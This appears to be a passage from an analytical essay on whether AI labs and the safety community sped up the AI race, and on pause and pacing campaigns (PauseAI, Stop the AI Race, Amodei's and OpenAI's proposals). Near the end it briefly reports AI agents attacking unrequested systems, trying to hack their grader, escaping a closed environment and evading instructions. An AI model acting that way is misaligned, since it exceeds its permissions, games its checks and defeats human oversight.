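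Part of the disagreement is about what limits progress. If advanced AI arrives whenever computing power becomes cheap enough, an extra lab hardly changes the date, but if it depends on a series of discoveries, making any of them earlier brings it closer. GPT-3 doesn't fit either case well, because the main discovery was that spending much more on computing power worked. A lab that convinces everyone else to spend more can bring the date forward even if others would eventually have invented everything it did.

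Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, has defended going faster at that stage. He guessed that the hardware overhang from slower progress would have done more harm than the extra safety work could have done good. Ellen replies that the spending also increased the supply of hardware. Microsoft built data centres for OpenAI, and Nvidia expanded production to fill them. Christiano's argument would be much stronger if the stock of chips had been fixed.

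Others argue that the race could have had worse leaders. One LessWrong commenter had expected AGI to come from finance or a purely commercial lab at Google, Microsoft or Facebook, and thought OpenAI and DeepMind were a clear improvement. This is a fair defence of DeepMind but a weaker one of OpenAI, because DeepMind was already ahead when Musk and Altman started OpenAI, and OpenAI's safety researchers could probably have found jobs at DeepMind.

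ChatGPT also brought AI to public attention. kmoptimal, in *The ChatGPT Moment*, grants that it may have accelerated the race but argues that people got to see the technology before Google, the makers of business software and the national-security state had fully absorbed it. That argument deserves some weight if voters are to restrain the labs. But the publicity also reached rivals. Under a forum post by Akash, *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, a commenter described a Peking University professor urging a Communist Party conference to go all-in on beating the United States to AGI. The commenter concluded that, "counterfactuals and uncertainties aside," the safety community had created the race, but nobody can judge that claim without considering the counterfactuals and uncertainties.

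In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Andrew Critch asked people to vilify OpenAI less, whatever its record. He recalled that safety advocates had been very rude to Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, between about 2015 and 2020, and thought those advocates were partly to blame for the low quality of LeCun's later opinions on AI risk. He worried that the public would treat Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei the same way. This is a reason to assign blame carefully, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI deserves any.

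### The money, the board seat and the staff

Like Musk, Jaan Tallinn was worried about AI and invested in DeepMind. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, bought a stake of about 1%. Anthropic's early money came largely from wealthy people allied with the safety community, and Amazon later invested $8 billion.

The most disputed grant is the $30 million Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017. According to Hoffman, it was the funder's largest grant up to then, bigger than its recent grants to four AI safety organisations combined. Open Philanthropy made the grant to gain influence, not because it thought OpenAI was short of money. The grant came with a board seat for Karnofsky.

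Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, but he didn't accept that OpenAI had been a negative force. He thought it took the risks more seriously than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also said the grant should be judged separately from OpenAI's overall record, since much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions.

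The money itself probably mattered little next to the $1 billion that Microsoft invested two years later. The seat's effect is harder to judge. One defender of the grant credits it with more work on alignment, and another pointed to OpenAI's promise in 2023 to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem over four years. But a sceptic noted that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of it after four years.

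OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, using its greatest power, but he was back within days. Karnofsky had already left the board, so this did not test his own influence. It does suggest that a few seats on a non-profit board offer little protection once investors and staff want something else.

Staff may have contributed more to the speed-up than money did. The forum participant who estimated a speed-up of six months to three years attributed nearly all of it to staff. They thought the grant had not caused most of these people to work at OpenAI, but still considered it good to have them there because of their safety work and influence. Other members of the community did direct people to the labs. A critic complained in 2021 that the 80,000 Hours job board prominently listed OpenAI posts unrelated to safety, and Ellen complained in 2025 that the organisation was still recommending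 that talented engineers join Anthropic.

Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, mentioned the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that one of the biggest effects of effective altruism's concern about AI had been to help create DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger didn't endorse this, but he said he had not seen the community grapple with it much.

### The case against Anthropic's founders

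Ellen published the fullest version of the charge in 2025, and said it was not a balanced analysis. The account begins before Anthropic existed. Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. Hao reports that for GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues argued for growing the models more gradually. Amodei planned to scale as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, so that OpenAI could use its lead to make the model safe.

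The plan depended on a decision Amodei did not control. OpenAI quickly turned GPT-3 into a commercial product, and he apparently felt that Altman had misled him. His team also published the scaling laws and a description of GPT-3, which makes little sense if the aim was to keep a lead.

Ellen argues that safety research helped make the product possible. Christiano, Amodei and others had developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. They meant it as a step towards aligning AI with human wishes, but it also made language models pleasant and predictable enough to sell.

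Hao's account documents most of these actions, and Ellen's conclusion that OpenAI would have scaled more slowly without Amodei's circle is plausible. An enhanced version of GPT-2 helped to win over Bill Gates, the last holdout at Microsoft, before the company invested its $1 billion. But Ellen acknowledges that others also pushed for scaling. Ilya Sutskever, who was officially in charge of the scaling work, wanted to test his own belief in bigger models, and Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible, so OpenAI might have reached the same scale another way.

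Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in a hurry because they expected the cost of competing to keep rising. At first they held back from releasing Claude, and in 2022 they used it for research. In March 2023 the company said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

A month later, a leaked pitch to investors described plans for a model ten times more capable than the best available at the time, which would cost a billion dollars over 18 months. Ellen lists later products in which Anthropic was ahead, including an agent that could operate a computer. He concedes that none was a major advance on the state of the art and that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI, but he still calls it reckless.

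By July 2026 Musk was calling Anthropic the leader in AI. A company in that position can no longer defend its releases by saying it is only following others, whatever one thinks of its earlier conduct.

Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which its good example would lead competitors towards safety. Its main tool was the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, a pledge not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic revised the policy and dropped the commitment to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. A safety-first lab is supposed to change the incentives of the race, but those incentives seem to have led Anthropic to weaken its own commitment. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) similarly says that the principles on which OpenAI and Anthropic were founded are giving way to an arms race for market share.

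### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

In November 2025 Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thinks AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in destroying it. He writes that in a wiser world, nobody would allow any AI company to build superintelligence with what it knows today.

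Carlsmith joined Anthropic anyway. He grants that it makes some marginal contribution to the race and to shorter timelines, but he judges that the good it can do is larger. He thinks a frontier company is unusually well placed to set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of it and support regulation, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he admits he is less sure than he would like to be. He also says that whether Anthropic does more good than harm wouldn't settle his own choice, because one person can do good inside an organisation that does harm.

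Carlsmith does not estimate either side of this balance, and he compares the world of 2025 with the same world without Anthropic. Ellen's complaint is mainly about what the founders did in 2019 and 2021. Someone could think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that closing it now would also be a mistake, since the other labs would keep what they have learned.

Alexander goes further than Carlsmith. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), he estimates that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10%, and thinks it could even speed AI up, because the staff and computing power would move to the leading lab. Karnofsky similarly thinks a walkout by worried people would slow things only slightly. A LessWrong commenter had argued the opposite by comparing the labs to runners in a race, which should take longer if two of the three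 fastest are banned. The comparison leaves out Alexander's point that researchers and chips can move to another lab. His percentage is a guess, though, and rivals might not absorb everyone who left.

The answer has probably changed over time. *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down*, an essay from a few years ago, argued that there was a decent chance nobody would replace the three labs, since no other major organisation had a serious plan for building AGI. By mid-2026, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies were releasing strong models, and xAI had become part of SpaceX. Now that the field is crowded, a lab leaving it matters less than a new lab joining did in 2015, when DeepMind had hardly any competition.

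Carlsmith also worries that Anthropic may already be taking too much of the safety community's talent. His concerns include groupthink, reluctance to criticize the company, and relying too heavily on a single organisation. He says he is mostly "biting the bullet" on making this worse by working there. He negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work there, and plans to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave. Most of the community's influence on Anthropic depends on people being willing to leave. He thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

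### Musk's admission

Musk has come to agree with part of Yudkowsky's charge. In July 2026 he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had then come out of OpenAI, and that this had unintentionally accelerated AI. "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI," he said (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). He said that one could either be sad about it or join in, and that he had joined in.

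This is a striking admission from a founder, but it adds little evidence about how much the race sped up. Musk also has reasons to put it this way, since he had spent years in a legal fight with OpenAI and now runs a competitor. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observes that his decision to be optimistic about AI conveniently serves his own interests.

Musk's lawsuit also didn't settle whether OpenAI sped up the race, or even whether it betrayed its founding purpose. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case on that ground, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). At the trial, Musk recalled many dinners about AI safety in 2015, including with Altman, and blamed the present acceleration on the absence of any agreement to limit AI, according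 to techyes' *Here we are in 2026 and AI is scary smart* (2026).

Musk's own account suggests that people could have slowed AI, though he treats what happened as proof that nobody can stop it. If founding OpenAI accelerated AI, then progress would have been slower without it, at least for a while, and in 2015 he and a few others were free not to found it.

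## PauseAI and the campaign for a joint halt

In December 2022 Grace complained that hardly anyone in her community was trying to slow AI, but within four months some of them were doing so publicly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A week later Yudkowsky wrote in Time that six months was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

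He thought governments were very unlikely to agree. The next day he explained that he had assumed the idea had no popular support, until his friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to it. It then seemed foolish to him not to say what ought to be done. He said there was no cleverer plan behind the article.

Yudkowsky's interviewer worried that he was raising the alarm too early, because GPT-4 wasn't dangerous and campaigners should save the public's alarm for a system that was. Yudkowsky agreed about GPT-4 but thought that waiting would make a halt harder. By the time of GPT-5, people might have built AI into everything. And because algorithms keep improving even when the law limits computing power, a later limit would leave less time before AI became dangerous. He looks right so far that waiting makes a halt politically harder. Ortutay (2026) reported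 in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised a record $81 billion, and every new shareholder has some reason to dislike a halt.

### From a street protest to a treaty

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023, and it held its first protest that May outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. The group now works in more than 14 countries. It wants a global pause on frontier research until people know how to build powerful AI safely. Yudkowsky, who is more pessimistic, didn't expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years and hoped people would use a pause to make humans more intelligent.

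PauseAI believes that many people already dislike the AI race but that politicians seldom hear from them. It expects protests, letters and meetings to turn this vague unease into pressure that politicians have to answer, which would give them a reason to act against a rich industry. They would still have little reason to act alone while other countries race, so the pressure has to lead to a treaty.

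PauseAI would enforce a treaty through the supply of chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of these chips, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. A few governments could therefore count the chips, record who buys them and inspect what the owners do with them.

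Under one detailed design for such an agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the number of calculations in any training run. Because neither side would trust the other, inspectors would track chips and verify their use. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. This ban addresses Yudkowsky's point about algorithms, but it would be much harder to enforce than a cap on computing power because developing new algorithms, unlike making chips, doesn't require a factory.

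The chip supply makes a treaty enforceable only until China's own chips are good enough, and it gives governments no reason to want one. The least developed part of the theory is how political will in several countries would lead to an agreement between two powers that distrust each other. This is also the part that protesters in London can influence least.

### The conditional pause

Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker who used to work in AI safety, focuses first on the companies. In September 2025 he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, asking Hassabis to promise that DeepMind would stop if the other major labs did. His campaign, Stop the AI Race, now asks all the leading labs for the same promise, which their chief executives could make immediately. PauseAI, a standing organisation, wants governments to bind everyone by treaty, but it also asks chief executives to endorse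 a pause as a first step towards binding international rules.

Trazzi asks labs to promise to pause if their rivals do, which is the copying strategy from Grace's third game. If the rivals refuse, a lab that made the promise remains free to continue and has given up nothing. A chief executive therefore can't justify refusing the promise by saying that stopping alone would be pointless because rivals would carry on.

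Karnofsky would expect some labs to refuse, since he thinks many of the players want to race. A refusal would defeat the pause, but the public would learn which companies were racing by choice.

Matching promises also don't start a pause by themselves. If every lab promises to stop once the others have stopped, they can all continue indefinitely without breaking their word. To pause together, they would need a common date, a definition of frontier development and someone to verify compliance. They might also need permission, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will require government support.

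The promise also depends on which companies count as major labs. If Chinese companies count, an American chief executive can comfortably make the promise, expecting never to have to keep it. If they don't, the executive can still use the old excuse about competition, citing Chinese rivals instead of American ones.

### Numbers, allies and critics

The protests have been small. PauseAI (2026) put its London march on 28 February at more than 300 people, though other counts were higher, and called it the largest protest so far specifically about AI. Nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco in March, and a protest in July drew about 400. PauseAI held another London rally on 21 November. Mills (2026) reports around 1,000 people in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, while Anadolu Agency reports only hundreds in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*.

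Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, said in February that each of its protests was bigger than the last. If the higher figure for November is right, the London crowd had roughly tripled in nine months. Growth elsewhere is less consistent. About two dozen people came to a September rally outside a software conference in San Francisco, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026).

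PauseAI has raised about $600,000 since 2023. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was fifty times as large.

Campaigners have sought allies to make up for their small numbers. In February PauseAI partnered with Pull the Plug, a group concerned mainly with harm from existing AI products. The organisers of a walkout across the United States on 20 October listed Stop the AI Race alongside National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, Women's March and Public Citizen (Irreplaceable, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*). KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that protesters that day wanted a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress.

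These partners could bring in many more people, but they don't all want the same thing. A pause on frontier AI development would leave today's chatbots and data centres running. Someone who marched because a chatbot had hurt a child might see little point in such a pause, and might settle for a law that does nothing to slow the race.

The alliance also gives some support to the worry about polarisation. Most of the American partners are on the political left, and if a pause becomes a left-wing cause, Republicans may oppose it whatever the evidence. But politicians can polarise an issue without help from protesters, so the subject might have become partisan even if campaigners had kept quiet. When Amodei, who is not a protester, called for slower development in September, Washington dismissed it as a hoax, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

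Critics inside the safety community used to fear most that campaigning would turn AI researchers against them, but events since then give this fear little support. In July 2026, after three years of protests, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to back an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The employees may have signed in spite of the protesters, and they asked for the ability to slow down, not for a pause. Still, so many would be unlikely to sign if the workforce had come to see every call for caution as an attack.

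The more serious objection is that China would race ahead while the West paused. PauseAI replies, correctly, that it is demanding a global pause. But the campaign could succeed only in part, because protests put pressure on governments that tolerate protest and on companies with offices in London and San Francisco. If those governments and companies stopped without a treaty, the result could be the one-sided pause that critics fear. Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, so a year's halt by the Americans alone could erase their lead.

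Leicht (2026) raises another objection in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, arguing that halting progress only to resume it later in a worse position looks like a blunder. He prefers "pacing", which means going faster or slower depending on how well institutions are coping. His objection is fair against a short pause with no plan for using the time. It applies less to PauseAI's version, which is supposed to last until the safety problem is solved, although that open-ended length makes it harder to get anyone to agree to it. Leicht admits that no one knows what pacing means in practice.

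### What the lab leaders have offered

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would favour a pause if every other company and country paused too. He said he thought so. PauseAI cites this as support in principle, and it is the closest that the head of a leading lab has come to Trazzi's promise. But Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question that assumed every country would pause as well as every lab, and he did not commit DeepMind to stopping.

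Amodei said at the same meeting that he too would prefer a slower pace, but that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology about as fast, and it would be very hard to get an enforceable agreement with them. If America stopped selling them chips, he argued, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work something out. He was describing a deal he might make if government policy changed, and he did not offer to stop on any terms.

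By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside the labs, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and governments would then seek an understanding with China while keeping their controls on chip exports. He made clear that pacing didn't mean halting training. Altman and Musk both responded favourably, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time. A company in that position has an obvious interest in rules that slow everyone down equally. Karpf also doubted that the industry should regulate itself.

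On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first, he values its benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Trazzi's campaign is for a conditional pause, which is designed for someone who would stop if the others did. By calling a pause undesirable, Amodei was saying that he would not want to stop even then.

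Amodei did announce some restraint. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and put off general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making later ones more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. According to Parekh, he calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead that he thinks American labs usually have over China, so the delay isn't trivial. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading. Investors may have liked the caution or thought it would cost little.

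On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so it does not argue for a halt. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

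Under Trazzi's conditional pause, each lab stops because the others have stopped, whereas under OpenAI's proposal each would stop at a threshold until its own safeguards were good enough, much as Anthropic's scaling policy required before the company loosened it. Altman and Brockman say that the rules must be shared so that careful labs don't fall behind, but they name no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it at the cost of human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI was keeping that commitment, because the proposal has no stated limit and no inspector.

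They did suggest a measure, perplexity, which Pachocki had put forward the week before. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A score of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, and admitted that this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

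Kaplan answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's equivalent curve and wrote that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. But he doubted that perplexity could serve as the basis for a limit, because labs could game the score and because it captures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of a model's usefulness comes from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which companies reward it for solving problems and writing code. A lab at the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, so the rule would push everyone towards more of it.

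Kaplan's technical objection seems right. It also shows how early these talks are. Two rivals have shared figures that labs usually keep secret, but they have not agreed on what to measure when setting a limit.

### Whether the protests caused any of this

The lab leaders give other reasons for their change of tone. Amodei writes that two things convinced him in September: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month after an agent escaped from its closed environment, and that the pause set it back against competitors. Ortutay also connects the growing pressure on the industry with models that seemed to evade human instructions.

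Executives have reasons not to credit protesters outside their offices, so their silence is weak evidence that the protests had no influence. The timing is consistent with some influence on Hassabis, because Trazzi had put almost the same question to him during a hunger strike four months before Davos. But an interviewer could easily have thought of the question without Trazzi, and Hassabis may have held the view for years.

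The evidence for pressure from inside the companies is better. Amodei's September essay took its title from the employees' statement of July and linked to it. The essay appeared days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Kaplan and Pachocki, who were comparing perplexity curves by December, had both signed the July statement. In the comments published with the statement, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another lab, and several others wrote about how fast AI research was accelerating, though the protesters may have swayed some of the signatories.
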